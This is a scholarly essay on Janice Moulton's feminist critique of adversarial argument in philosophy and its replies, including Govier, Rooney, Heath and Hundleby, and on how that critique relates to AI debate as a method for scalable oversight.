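# The feminist critique of the adversary method in philosophy and its bearing on AI debate

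## What is the adversary method, and why does it matter for AI?

Philosophers use the adversary method to test a claim by exposing it to the strongest opposition, chiefly through counterexamples. One philosopher states a general claim, another looks for a case that disproves it, and the claim stands as long as nobody finds one. Philosophers in English-speaking universities learn the method early and use it constantly. In 1983 Janice Moulton, a philosopher at Smith College, argued that her profession had mistaken this one method for the whole of good reasoning. Her paper is a work of feminist philosophy, and a long dispute followed over whether argument has to be a contest.

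AI research has its own form of organised opposition. In 2018, three researchers proposed training AI systems by having two argue against each other in front of a judge. They hoped this would let people supervise machines whose work they could no longer check themselves.

### The method in one exchange

For example, one old definition of knowledge is justified true belief, which means that a person knows something when she believes it, it is true, and she has good reason to believe it.

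Suppose a woman glances at a station clock that reads three and concludes that it is three o'clock. She is right, and she has good reason for her belief because the clock has kept good time for years. But the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is justified and true, yet most philosophers who hear the story deny that she knows the time, because she was right by luck. The American philosopher Edmund Gettier made objections of this kind famous in 1963.

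A defender of the old answer can revise it to say that knowledge is justified true belief that does not rest on any falsehood. The woman falsely assumed that the clock was running, so she no longer counts as knowing. The opponent then offers another counterexample. A man drives through a district where, unknown to him, the locals have put up dozens of painted barn fronts with nothing behind them. By chance he looks at the only real barn and thinks, correctly, that it is a barn. He does not seem to have reasoned from anything false, yet many philosophers say that he does not know either. Others think he does, and the two sides may end up arguing about the example instead of the claim.

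Each objection is a deductive argument. If every justified true belief is knowledge, then the woman knows the time. She does not, so the claim is false, and one such case is enough to refute it. The exchange requires no ill will, and one person can go through it alone with an imagined opponent. After two rounds, however, the defender has learned that two accounts of knowledge fail and still has no account that works.

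Moulton sets out a serious rationale for the adversary method in *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (1983, reprinted 2003) before she attacks it. Proponents argue that a thesis that has survived the hardest criticism is more likely to be correct than one that has met only mild criticism, and that any gentler test would give the thesis an unfair advantage. They admit that the test is fallible, since an opponent may overlook the fatal objection and a defender may overlook a good reply. But because nobody has a certain way of telling good philosophy from bad, they conclude that severe opposition is the best test available.

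### Moulton's paper, and what makes it feminist

Moulton's paper, "A Paradigm of Philosophy: The Adversary Method", appeared in *Discovering Reality*, a collection edited by Sandra Harding and Merrill Hintikka. The term "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who held that scientists in a mature field share a theory and also beliefs about which questions are good and which methods are acceptable. Moulton thought philosophers had a paradigm of this sort, which she called the Adversary Paradigm. Under it, philosophers treat the adversary method as the only or best way to do and evaluate philosophy.

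Moulton objects mainly to treating the adversary method as the paradigm of philosophy. If it were "merely one procedure among many", she writes, there might be little to object to except that hostile conditions are unlikely to bring out people's best reasoning. So a philosopher can accept her whole argument and still use counterexamples.

The critique begins with its feminist part, which concerns aggression. Moulton observes that calling something aggressive is normally a criticism, since the word describes an unprovoked, hostile attack. But it is close to praise when people apply it to men, or to workers in sales, management, law, politics and philosophy, because it then suggests energy, ambition and competence. If enough people see aggression as a sign of competence, anyone who wants to look competent has reason to behave aggressively, whether or not the aggression does any good.

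That pressure falls unequally on men and women. People tend to credit even mild men with aggression, and to excuse men's real aggression as natural. They notice the slightest aggression in a woman and find it more unpleasant than in a man. A woman may even seem aggressive, and therefore unnatural, merely because she is good at her work.

Some feminists responded by encouraging women to be more aggressive. Moulton instead questions the link between aggression and competence. She points out that a friendly manner does not stop anyone from persuading customers, convincing a jury or teaching students, and that someone intent on defeating one rival may give the advantage to another. She offers no data for these observations about working life. Philosophy has built aggression into its methods, she suggests, "perhaps tricked by the conflation of aggression and competence". Her later objections do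 not depend on this tentative explanation, because they concern what adversarial reasoning can and cannot establish rather than how philosophers came to favour it.

Moulton's critique does not depend on women reasoning differently from men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Argumentation* reports that psychology and sociology reveal no significant gender differences in the mental processes of inference, but that there are differences in how people communicate, with women's practices often reflecting values such as connection and inclusion. These findings are compatible with her critique, which concerns what a profession rewards and recognises as good reasoning. Much of it would apply even to a philosophy department with no women.

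Catherine Hundleby (2021), in *"Argument and Social Justice" and "Reasoning for Change"*, traces feminist theorising about argument at least as far back as Moulton's paper. By her account, various approaches emerged in the 1990s, the discussion then largely subsided, and a special issue of the journal *Informal Logic* revived it in 2010. Part of this discussion is now called the "adversariality debate". Adversariality is the degree to which an exchange of arguments sets its participants against each other.

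### Scalable oversight and AI debate

Developers of AI systems rely on human feedback. People rate a system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards the ones they prefer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the limits of this approach. People can do some tasks themselves, such as classifying an image, and a system can learn these by imitation. They can't do others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but they can still recognise a good performance. On harder tasks, people can't tell whether an answer is right even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot.

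Scalable oversight refers to methods by which weaker supervisors can judge the work of more capable AI systems. Researchers differ slightly on how capable the systems must be before the problem arises. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) refers to systems more intelligent than humans, while *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) requires only that they might outperform humans on most of the skills needed for a task. Even the weaker condition makes oversight difficult. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science research project on its own. Many such tasks also have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so a human has to check the result because an automatic test can't.

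AI debate is one of the main proposals for solving this problem. Two AI systems receive the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements for their own side. A judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a judge who could never have found a flaw unaided may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. Irving and colleagues think experiments are needed to tell whether the claim holds in a given setting.

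*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, debated whether a factual claim was true or false, with sources to cite. In each of three rounds, a human judge could question either side or ask for clarification. The judges recorded a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the debate, so that the researchers could see what the arguments had changed.

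AI debate clearly resembles the adversary method. In both, someone makes a claim, an opponent with a strong incentive to find fault looks for one, and the claim gains support if it survives. Irving and colleagues, who designed AI debate, also hold that a system that abandons its line of argument for a better one has admitted defeat and should lose. Philosophers tend to object to this feature of adversarial argument. Irving and colleagues concede that it is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. They accept it because they care about the end of training, when each system should already be using the best arguments it can find.

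### Questions without an answer key

Most of the questions AI debate has to deal with are not philosophical, and on many subjects someone can find out afterwards whether the judge was right. Philosophical questions seldom allow that. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) define conceptual questions in a way that covers these difficult cases. They are questions for which we have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, but on which we can make progress by considering and debating arguments.

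Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not, because scientists broadly agree on how to look for the answer, even though finding it may take years. Many practical subjects contain both kinds of question. For voting rules, Cooper and colleagues consider it a conceptual question what properties a good rule should have, but not whether a given set of axioms is inconsistent, since a proof can settle that. The requirement that arguments can make progress presumably excludes matters of taste, which also lack a ground truth but which nobody expects to make progress on by arguing.

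The nature of knowledge is also a conceptual question by this test. The stopped-clock example is persuasive because people who hear it tend to agree that the woman doesn't know the time, and no measurement could prove a dissenter wrong.

This makes it hard to find out whether AI debate works in philosophy. Experiments have mostly used questions with established answers, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* points out. On such questions, a debater who defends the wrong answer is in effect lying, and researchers can count how often the judge sides with the truth. Without established answers, they can't make that count, so they can't tell whether a debate that convinced the judge uncovered the truth or whether one debater was just more persuasive.

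This matters in practice because some people intend to use AI for philosophy. Cooper and colleagues describe their central objective as enabling AI for the debate of conceptual issues. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* asks whether AI systems could discover the moral facts, if there are any, or otherwise work out a compromise among reasonable moral theories. One of its reasons for optimism is that philosophy needs few physical experiments, so very large numbers of capable AI systems could work on it even where limited access to the physical world slowed other research. If that is right, machines could one day produce a great deal of philosophical argument, and how people train and check those machines would shape it.

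### The question, and how little there is on it

If opposition is a poor general route to truth in philosophy, should AI systems be trained and checked by it on philosophical questions?

Moulton could be right about philosophers and debate could still work for AI. Some of her objections are about people, who reason badly under hostility and may hold a belief more firmly after losing a public argument about it. AI debate is meant to inform a judge, so it may not matter whether the loser is convinced. But she also objects that counterexamples can refute a claim without giving any positive reason to accept another, and this would seem to hold whether a person or an AI produces them.

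As of October 2026, searches of preprints and the wider web found no work that applies Moulton's critique, or feminist argumentation theory more generally, to AI debate. Cooper and colleagues, who work on the kind of question Moulton had in mind, cite several papers on AI debate but none on feminist argumentation theory.

The closest AI work to the feminist critique is *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Jiang and colleagues worry that debate rewards a system for persuading the judge, which is not always the same as being honest. They propose replacing debate with disagreement resolution, a protocol in which two AI systems look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. This sounds much like what feminist critics have wanted from human argument, but Jiang and colleagues say they drew the idea from mediation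 and conflict resolution.

Another point of contact is *Elenchus* (2026), which describes a system where a person develops a position in dialogue with an AI opponent and keeps authority over which inferences hold. The name is the Greek word for Socrates' questioning, which leads a person from premises they accept to see that a belief of theirs is wrong. *Elenchus* groups the system with AI debate as a good use of adversarial structure. Moulton, however, thought it a mistake to see Socrates' questioning as adversarial, so the two literatures differ on what the word means. Applying her objections to AI debate is, for now, an inference that nobody seems to have tested in print.

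## What did Moulton argue?

In her opening pages, Moulton tries to separate aggression from competence. The linguist Robin Lakoff, for example, had objected that women learn to avoid blunt questions and assertions, and had assumed that blunt speech is more powerful. Moulton replies that polite speech full of hesitations can also signal great power, because it gives an impression of careful thought and gets listeners on the speaker's side. Lakoff herself had noticed that many male academics talk this way. Moulton adds that in professions where people often change jobs, today's competitors may be tomorrow's colleagues, so making enemies is a bad strategy.

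The arguments about method that follow are largely independent of Moulton's concern about women and aggression, as Rooney observes in *Philosophy, Adversarial Argumentation, and Embattled Reason* (2010).

### The analogy with science

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, held that the reasoning that matters in science is deductive. A scientist proposes a law of the form "All A's are B's", and other scientists look for an A that is not a B. One such case refutes the law. On this view it does not matter how the scientist arrived at the law or how it fits with her other beliefs.

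Kuhn disagreed, arguing that scientists rarely drop a theory because of one awkward case. They replace it when a rival answers questions they consider more important, even if the rival can't answer some questions that the old theory could. Most of the time they are working out the details of their theory rather than trying to refute it, and no single description covers all the good reasoning involved.

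Moulton writes that by the early 1980s philosophers widely accepted something like Kuhn's view of science but still treated their own subject as Popper had treated physics. Under the Adversary Paradigm, philosophical reasoning is, or ought to be, deductive, and research consists of finding counterexamples to general claims in an unimpassioned debate between opponents. She expects some philosophers to accept that philosophy differs from science in this way and to answer "So much the worse for science", because they think philosophy, at least, can be objective.

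They can give that answer because the analogy doesn't prove that philosophers and scientists reason alike. Moulton says she is relying on the kinship that philosophers claim with science. Calling a method a paradigm isn't an objection to it either. Kuhn thought scientists achieved a great deal under their paradigms, and Moulton concedes that any paradigm in philosophy will restrict how people evaluate reasoning. Her case therefore depends on the particular harms she describes.

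Moulton's argument also depends on the method being dominant, which she supports with examples. In *The Authority of the Fallacies Approach to Argument Evaluation*, Hundleby (2010) later examined how critical thinking textbooks teach students to spot fallacies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, twenty-four of the thirty textbooks showed the marks of the adversary method, namely a narrow framing of the issue and an emphasis on decisive refutation. The six by specialists in argumentation did not. This is decent evidence about what philosophers without special training in argument teach beginners, but weaker evidence about how they do research, where the standards may be quite different.

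### Is the adversarial test the severest one?

According to Moulton, proponents defend the adversary method mainly because it tests claims severely. They also say it is the only way to get the best of both sides, and they advise writers to address an imagined opponent and gather all the evidence they can.

Moulton disputes one assumption in this defence, that a non-adversarial evaluation must be weaker. Her first reason draws on a point she finds in Plato's *Meno*, that people who disagree about everything can't debate. Debaters must share some premises and agree on what counts as a good argument, which data are relevant and how to decide the winner.

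This causes little trouble when the disagreement is isolated. But most beliefs belong to a larger system. For example, the belief that criminals should suffer because they deserve to is tied to beliefs about free will, blame and the purpose of the state. An opponent who rejects the whole outlook still has to pick one claim to dispute and grant most of the rest for the sake of argument. Moulton thinks this can distort the position under attack and artificially slow the development of thought.

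Winning may not achieve much either, because a defender of punishment whose argument is refuted can repair it or rely more on another argument for the same conclusion. People are unlikely to give up a whole system of ideas until they have a different one to adopt. Moulton therefore suggests that it could be more effective to show how other premises and data support an alternative system than to give counterexamples, even when these are easy to find.

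The charge of distortion seems the weakest part of Moulton's argument. Philosophers have a standard way to grant a premise without believing it, and a careful writer can say which premises she has granted this way. Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, counts the distinction between entertaining a proposition and affirming it among his discipline's norms, as Daily Nous reported in *Philosophical Norms & Cancel Culture* (2024). And when a defender repairs an argument after an objection, the repair is sometimes an improvement. Moulton's argument about scope is stronger, because even a severe test of a single claim doesn't test the premises that both sides share.

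She also thinks the adversary method can be too lenient. Some philosophical claims are "programmatic", meaning that their author gives a few examples that fit and predicts that someone can develop a theory to cover the rest. If a critic produces a counterexample, the author treats it as a detail to work out later. Moulton admits that any thesis worth having is programmatic to some extent, since it has implications beyond itself. She objects to claims that survive only because the theory behind them is too undeveloped to refute. Her example is sense-data theories, which hold that we directly perceive items such as patches of colour rather than physical objects. She thinks philosophers gave up on these theories without disproving them, because they lost hope that anyone would fill in the details.

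Moulton says that many papers of her time spent most of their length attacking other people's claims and ended with an unsupported conjecture of their own. An opponent can also object that such a conjecture is only a sketch and doesn't explain how something works, so the leniency toward sketches comes more from treating counterexamples as decisive than from having opponents. Even so, this leniency undermines the claim that adversarial testing is always the most severe kind.

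### Socrates and the history of philosophy

Moulton says that philosophers who see their subject as a contest between adversaries tend to read its history that way. They treat earlier writers as if they had been answering adversaries, when some were trying to explain human nature or lay a foundation for science. They also leave out writers who don't fit this pattern. She suggests this may be why philosophers now leave Emerson and Carlyle, who presented a system of ideas without arguing against anyone, to English departments.

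Moulton's main example is Socrates, usually seen as the model adversarial philosopher. Translators usually translate "elenchus", the word for his method of questioning, as "refutation". Moulton thinks this is misleading, because someone can refute a claim in front of an audience without convincing the person who holds it, whereas the elenchus succeeds only if that person is convinced. It is meant to unsettle cherished convictions so that people can begin to inquire with a more open mind. A public defeat often does the opposite, because the loser can blame a poor performance or an unfair hearing.

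Moulton supports this reading with details from the dialogues. In the *Euthydemus*, Plato contrasts Socrates with a jeering, belligerent questioner. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates teases Polus to get him to change his style, and he answers the insults of Callicles with praise. He flirts with Meno when Meno resists his questions, and he makes the boy Lysis laugh. Moulton says that when people do get angry with him, they are angry because he has shaken an idea they care about, not because he has treated them as enemies. In her account, he withholds his own opinions so that others won't accept them too easily. She sees him as a playful and helpful teacher, whereas scholars such as Richard Robinson saw him as an insincere and ironic debater.

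Some passages outside Moulton's selection fit her reading less well. In the first book of the *Republic*, Thrasymachus blushes when he loses the argument and afterwards says he will just nod along. Later in the *Gorgias*, Callicles keeps answering only to please Gorgias. If the elenchus succeeds only by convincing, it fails with both men, yet Socrates continues while others listen. Moulton grants that a person could use the elenchus to win a point. Her evidence shows that Socrates often had another aim, so philosophers can't cite him as proof that their subject was adversarial from the start, but it doesn't show that he never argued to win.

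### Egoists, sceptics and the choice of problems

If the best test of a view is the most extreme opposition, philosophers have a reason to seek out extreme opponents. Moulton says this is why they address moral theories to egoists and theories of knowledge to sceptics, who deny that we know anything. Unlike ordinary selfish people, who put themselves first but still have friends and loyalties, the egoist in philosophy textbooks has no moral beliefs at all and, in Moulton's words, "does not care who comes second, third, or last".

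Moulton argued that because the most extreme claim about something is that it doesn't exist, philosophers spend much of their effort trying to prove that things exist. They argue that free will exists and that determinism is therefore false, without explaining what free will would be. They go over the old arguments for God's existence and leave the nature of God to divinity schools. *The adversary paradigm*, a post about Moulton's paper on the blog The Non Sequitur, compares this to inviting Holocaust deniers to speak in a history course for the sake of opposition, which would probably draw attention away from the questions historians dispute.

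Moulton seems to complain that philosophers give egoists too much attention and egoism itself too little. She objects to a standard argument that egoism is not an ethical theory because an egoist would not want to recommend it to others. The two complaints are compatible because philosophers treat the egoist as someone to answer, and so do not examine egoism for its own sake or ask how it connects with other ideas.

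Moulton doesn't consider that a sceptic can be useful even if nobody believes her, because trying to answer her may reveal what our ordinary reasons for belief amount to. This would justify giving sceptics some attention, but not making them central to the theory of knowledge.

Moulton thinks the paradigm also limits which answers philosophers will accept. In ethics, many have assumed there must be one supreme moral principle. If moral reasoning is deduction and two principles yield opposite verdicts on the same act, only a higher principle could decide between them. This leaves out the possibility that people can weigh conflicting principles without deducing an answer, or that some dilemmas have no guaranteed solution. Similarly, philosophers of language turned questions about what a sentence means into questions about what we can deduce from it.

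Moulton's explanation is not always convincing. She says philosophers deny that creatures without language can reason because philosophers recognise only adversarial reasoning, and arguing with an opponent requires words. As evidence she cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that thinking is a kind of language. He could have had many reasons for writing that, and the remark has nothing to do with opponents.

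### The violinist

Moulton's longest example is a paper she admires, Thomson's (1971) *A Defense of Abortion*. Thomson grants her opponents the premise that a fetus is a person from conception. They reason that every person has a right to life, that this right outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in her body, and that abortion is therefore wrong.

Thomson asks the reader to imagine waking up in bed back to back with a famous, unconscious violinist. He has a fatal kidney ailment, and only the reader has the right blood type to help, so the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped the reader and connected the two so that the reader's kidneys can clean the blood of both. The violinist will recover if the reader stays connected for nine months, but will die if the reader disconnects now. Staying would be a great kindness, but Thomson expects people to find it outrageous that anyone should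 have to. The violinist is a person with a right to life, as her opponents say the fetus is, yet the reader may disconnect him. So a right to life does not by itself include a right to use someone else's body.

Moulton says Thomson's argument is as effective against adversaries as any argument could be. She misdescribes it once, writing that it shows the fetus may have no right to life, which Thomson explicitly says she is not arguing. But Moulton soon states the point correctly, and her objection does not depend on this mistake.

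Moulton objects that the argument leaves out most of what matters to a woman deciding whether to have an abortion. Her pregnancy resulted from sex, so she may feel guilt or loyalty. Only women bear the effects, which helps to keep them in a position of little power. The child might resemble people she loves. It might be born helpless into a situation that nobody can manage, or bring shame and hardship on others. She may have to ask when her duties to friends override her other duties, and whether a decent person should avoid a life of resentment and dependence. People reason seriously about these things and come to very different decisions. Moulton says that philosophers have largely ignored this reasoning because it is too complex and interrelated to evaluate by counterexample.

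Moulton doesn't think a better analogy would help. To construct one, a philosopher picks out the features the opponent relies on and finds another case that shares them but is different and clear enough for people to judge calmly. Leaving things out is an advantage for this purpose. But someone who has to decide what to do needs to know all the important features and how they affect one another. An analogy with only some of them may lead her to the wrong decision, and one with all of them would probably be another case of unwanted pregnancy, about which she would be equally unsure.

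However, some of Thomson's cases other than the violinist add features that Moulton lists as missing. To deal with pregnancies that follow from voluntary sex, Thomson describes a woman who opens a window to air a stuffy room and lets in a burglar. Thomson says it would be absurd to claim that he may stay because the woman knew burglars exist. In another story, people-seeds drift through the air like pollen, and one takes root in the carpet despite the best screens available. Thomson also shortens the violinist's treatment to one hour and says that refusing would then be indecent, though not unjust. She notes that no American state legally compelled any man to give even minimal help to a stranger, while most compelled women to make large sacrifices for the unborn.

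A philosopher can use a series of analogies to bring in, one at a time, the features that a single analogy leaves out. Moulton could reply, and it seems rightly, that this still does not show how those features interact, and that Thomson barely discusses the consequences of having a child, which are central for many women. But Moulton's claim that no analogy can include everything is a weaker objection to a series of analogies than to a single one.

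The example also supports Moulton's general point that counterexamples can rule out alternatives but cannot construct one, though Thomson's paper gives some reason to question this point too. After using the violinist to challenge the idea that a right to life is a right not to be killed, Thomson considers replacing it with a right not to be killed unjustly. She ends with the position that a frightened fourteen-year-old pregnant through rape may of course choose abortion, while a woman in her seventh month who only wants to avoid postponing a trip abroad would be acting indecently. The counterexamples helped her find this position by showing where the old one failed, but they don't establish it, since she still has to rely on further judgments about decency and justice.

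### Moulton's alternatives

One alternative is to judge a piece of reasoning by its place in a larger system of ideas. A reader of Descartes would normally ask whether his proofs of God's existence are valid. Moulton would also ask why he needed them, what premises would make his argument a good one, and how his concept of God relates to his concepts of causation and matter. She says historians of philosophy and science already work this way, so nobody has to invent a new form of reasoning.

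This is a good way to understand Descartes, but it is less clear how it would settle a disagreement. Two coherent systems can contradict each other, and a false system can be as coherent as a true one. Moulton says little about how to choose between systems, apart from asking which is more plausible or worthwhile.

Her other, more radical proposal is that perhaps some reasoning needs experience, so that people with different lives will hold different philosophical positions that no argument can reconcile. As an illustration, she suggests that belief in God may be associated with a lack of control over one's future. Such a belief would be rational for the very young, the very old, the poor and the helpless, because it helps them make sense of the world and keeps up their spirits. People who feel able to run their own lives do not get the same benefit.

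This explanation of why people believe in God could be tested by asking them, but it doesn't show that their experience gives them evidence. A belief can comfort a person whether or not it is true, yet in her illustration Moulton treats the comfort as showing that the belief is rational. Other examples would have supported her point better. Someone who has lived in poverty, for instance, may know things that bear on a theory of justice, and people without that experience may never raise them in an argument.

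Both proposals are brief and come at the end of a paper that is mostly criticism. Moulton herself describes them as programmatic. The rest of the paper is fairly adversarial. She states her opponents' case at its strongest, attacks the assumption it rests on and uses Socrates as a counterexample to their historical account. This would be a contradiction only if she had rejected the adversary method altogether.

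Moulton objects to the adversary method's monopoly in philosophy. Hicks (2013), in *The Adversarial Method*, quotes an earlier version of Moulton's paper, "Duelism in Philosophy" (1980), which makes the same concession without the later reservation about hostile conditions. Hicks concludes that Moulton does not think the method essentially flawed, only unsuited to most of the situations in which people reason. Listing the good results that counterexamples have produced therefore does not answer Moulton. A critic would have to show that philosophers lose nothing by relying on counterexamples so heavily.

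### Is the problem opposition or deduction?

Moulton treats several separable things as one. According to Rooney, Jean Grimshaw complained in 1987 that Moulton's argument shifts from the relation between two people in a debate to the relation between a person and a theory. Rooney adds that hostility is a different problem from the dominance of reasoning built around opponents, who are often respectful. Govier (2021), in *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, points out that one can dispute a claim without opposing the person who makes it.

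Another element is deductivism, which here means the view that a conclusion follows from its premises only if it follows necessarily. Bermejo-Luque (2020), in *What is Wrong with Deductivism?*, distinguishes this from the view that we should interpret all ordinary arguments as deductive. Deductivism and opposition don't require each other. A mathematician can prove a theorem alone, while barristers oppose each other using testimony and probabilities and seldom offer a strict proof.

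Several of Moulton's objections apply more to deductivism, or to the use of counterexamples, than to opposition between philosophers. She criticises the demand for one supreme moral principle and argues that counterexamples cannot build a theory, but a philosopher working alone could make both mistakes. Her objections to public defeat and to the attention given to egoists and sceptics do concern opponents. The need for shared premises is harder to classify because it arises in any discussion, though it matters most where someone has to win.

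According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moulton describes a combination of adversarial arguing and deductive logic. On that reading, she need not say which of the two causes the harm, because philosophers of her time had adopted both. But the remedy depends on which it is. Opponents can ask which theory explains more, or whether a theory rests on the wrong experiences. A discipline that encouraged such questions could meet many of her objections and still argue as vigorously as before. Philosophical audiences already do some of this. According to IAI's *Should We Do Philosophy In Dialogue or Debate?*, questioners at philosophy lectures look for ambiguities and fallacies as well as counterexamples, while the rest of the audience follows the exchange like a chess match.

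### Heath's defence of adversarial philosophy

In *Adversarialism in Philosophy*, on the blog In Due Course, Heath writes that nearly every question after a philosophy talk is a version of "here's why I think you're wrong", and he argues that this is worth preserving. He doesn't mention Moulton, but his argument bears directly on hers.

He first distinguishes adversarial questions from bad manners. Academic surgeons, whom he knows through his wife, constantly shout and swear at one another, but at research talks they ask gentle questions and save their real opinions for the hallway. They told him that hard questions are unnecessary because journal referees will catch the mistakes. They ask tougher questions when they review how patients in their own hospital were treated, where they have no such safeguard.

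Heath thinks philosophers are always in that second situation. They lack the controls and replication that protect scientists from confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what one already thinks, so they have to rely almost entirely on each other. Heath admits that he puts great effort into supporting his own views and almost none into asking what would prove them false. He can work this way because his colleagues love trying to prove him wrong.

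Heath gives the example of a talk in which a distinguished colleague argued that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms is a consequentialist document, one that justifies rights by their results. The colleague interpreted each of the major rights this way. Heath asked how someone who believed in rights regardless of their results would have to word one to rule out that reading. The colleague had no answer, and said afterwards that he had never thought about it.

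This is a good argument for having critics, and Moulton gives no comparable account of how philosophers would catch their own errors without them. But it supports a narrower conclusion than Heath's claim that this disciplinary culture is the only thing keeping philosophers connected to the world. Because of confirmation bias, philosophers need other people to look for their mistakes, but those people need not be trying to win. Govier observes that a critic whose objections help someone improve her account is more like an aide than an opponent. Heath's question at the talk fits this description, and a reader commented under his post that it could pass for a request for clarification.

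Heath also concedes much of what Moulton says about constructive work. In his experience, economists will sometimes suggest a better way to construct a model, whereas philosophers never offer positive suggestions. He finds this frustrating but accepts it as an unavoidable drawback of critical thinking, though Moulton would ask why the whole discipline should have to accept it.

Moulton's point about shared premises raises a further difficulty for him. Trained philosophers are likely to catch a speaker's private blind spots, but much less likely to catch an assumption that they and the speaker all make, however hard they try to prove each other wrong.

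## Must argument be a contest?

Moulton's critique assumes that philosophers could reason together without being adversaries. If every argument sets people against each other, they can't, and the most anyone can ask is that they argue politely. Trudy Govier, a Canadian philosopher, came close to this conclusion in her 1999 book *The Philosophy of Argument*. She agreed that hostility spoils arguments, but thought that some opposition might remain even without it.

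### From holding a belief to having an opponent

Govier called a practice adversarial if its roles make opponents of the people who fill them, as the roles of prosecution and defence do in court. To show why arguing might be such a practice, she took a person who holds some claim, X, and reasoned in six steps:

1. I hold X.
2. I think X is correct.
3. I think not-X is incorrect.
4. I think people who hold not-X are wrong, or are making a mistake.
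5. If I have to argue for X, I will be arguing against not-X.
6. People who hold not-X are my opponents, as far as X and my argument for it are concerned.

She presented steps 2 to 4 as following from the step before, and put question marks beside steps 5 and 6.

Suppose an engineer thinks a bridge is safe and her colleague thinks it isn't. She therefore thinks he is mistaken, and if she argues for her view, she argues against his. That makes him her opponent on this question, even if they are good friends and stay calm. Govier called this minimal adversariality, and it arises because anyone committed to a claim is also committed to denying whatever is logically incompatible with it. Ancillary adversariality is the hostility that people may add, such as name-calling, belligerence, dogmatism and lack of empathy. Govier replied to Moulton that philosophers could get rid of the hostility and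 still oppose each other's claims.

### Rooney's reply

Rooney answered Govier in *Feminism and Argumentation* (2003) and at greater length in her 2010 paper. She objects first to step 4. The engineer, Rooney argues, can think her colleague's belief is false without adding that *he* is wrong, which shifts the judgment from the belief to the person. Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and Argumentation*, finds this puzzling, because saying that someone has a false belief seems to be the same as saying that he is wrong about it. Casey seems right about the logic, but Rooney's objection is stronger if she is describing a habit, since people often take "you're wrong" personally.

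Rooney has a stronger case against steps 5 and 6. The engineer could say that she is arguing *with* her colleague, because she is considering his evidence and reasoning with it, even if she ends up where she started. It is odd to call him an opponent when he is offering considerations on the question she wants to answer. Rooney then adds a seventh step that Govier did not write. If the engineer changes her mind, people say that she lost the argument and he won. But if anyone gained, she did, because she replaced a probably false belief with a probably true one, while he believes what he believed before.

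This assumes that the better-supported belief prevailed. If the bridge was safe and the colleague was just a better talker, the engineer has lost a true belief. Rooney shows that being corrected is not a defeat, but people can also lose arguments when they are right.

Rooney thinks disagreement drives good philosophy, including feminist philosophy, and she doesn't want less of it. She also allows that some arguments about what to do may need to be somewhat adversarial, for instance when someone's integrity or self-respect is under threat, and says a form of "just war" may apply there. Her main complaint is that describing arguers as opponents misdescribes what happens when people try to find out what is true.

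### Argument as war

That language is part of a larger metaphor. English speakers talk of defending positions, attacking weak points and shooting down objections. In their 1980 book *Metaphors We Live By*, George Lakoff and Mark Johnson used "argument is war" as their first example of a metaphor that shapes what people do as well as how they talk. Daniel Cohen, a philosopher of argument, complained in 1995 that this metaphor divides arguers into winners and losers and reduces complex questions to two opposing sides. He suggested barn-raising and cross-pollination as replacements.

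Rooney asks why philosophers, who teach students not to attack the person, accepted this imagery so easily. She traces it to an older story in which reason is under attack, often from forces that philosophers described as feminine. Plato compared defending one's knowledge of the good to surviving a battle. Aristotle likened the rational and irrational parts of the soul to husband and wife. John Locke, while warning against figurative language, compared eloquence to "the fair sex", by whom men enjoy being deceived. Rooney argues that if reasoning already means fighting something off, it is natural to see two people who reason together as fighters too.

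These quotations show that the imagery is old and often came with contempt for women. They are weaker evidence that it explains how philosophers argue today, since people can keep using a phrase after the attitude behind it has gone.

In 2011, the American philosopher Scott Aikin defended war and sport as metaphors for argument. *Arguments for Non-adversariality are not Self-refuting* (Kiš 2025) summarises his reasoning. Wars can be just or unjust, and athletes compete within agreed rules, so Aikin blames the abuse of adversariality rather than adversariality itself. Aikin also reports being on the receiving end of "cross pollinations" that felt quite adversarial.

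Whether new metaphors would make people argue better is an empirical question, and neither side offers much evidence on it. Kiš says cognitive science research shows that metaphors influence behaviour, but he cites Lakoff and Johnson, whose book analyses language and doesn't measure how people argue.

### Reasoning without an opposite side

Hundleby (2013), in *Aggression, Politeness, and Abstract Adversaries*, disputes the beginning of Govier's chain. People hold many beliefs without noticing them, so a person can believe X without ever thinking "X is correct". Even fewer people go on to judge that not-X is incorrect. Someone who walks into her kitchen expecting to find milk has not usually considered and rejected the possibility that there is none. That kind of reflection takes time and often training. Hundleby thinks Govier mistakes critical thinking for thinking in general.

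Disagreement also doesn't always involve contradictory claims. If one person says it is cold outside and another says it is beautiful, both may be right. Sometimes nobody holds the opposite view. Hundleby gives the example of a teacher who explains why water expands when it freezes, and so persuades a student that the ice-cube tray may overflow. In another example, a physicist builds the equipment for a chemistry experiment and a statistician does the calculations. Each may have to convince the others that a technique will work, but Hundleby sees this as a lack of understanding that they can overcome by sharing what they know, not as opposition. She thinks theorists such as Govier refuse to count these exchanges as arguments only because they presume that argument must be adversarial.

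The teacher is the better example of argument without a contest, because a student who had no opinion about ice is nobody's opponent. But a chemist who needs convincing can presumably doubt the statistician's method, and a careful one would look for reasons it might fail.

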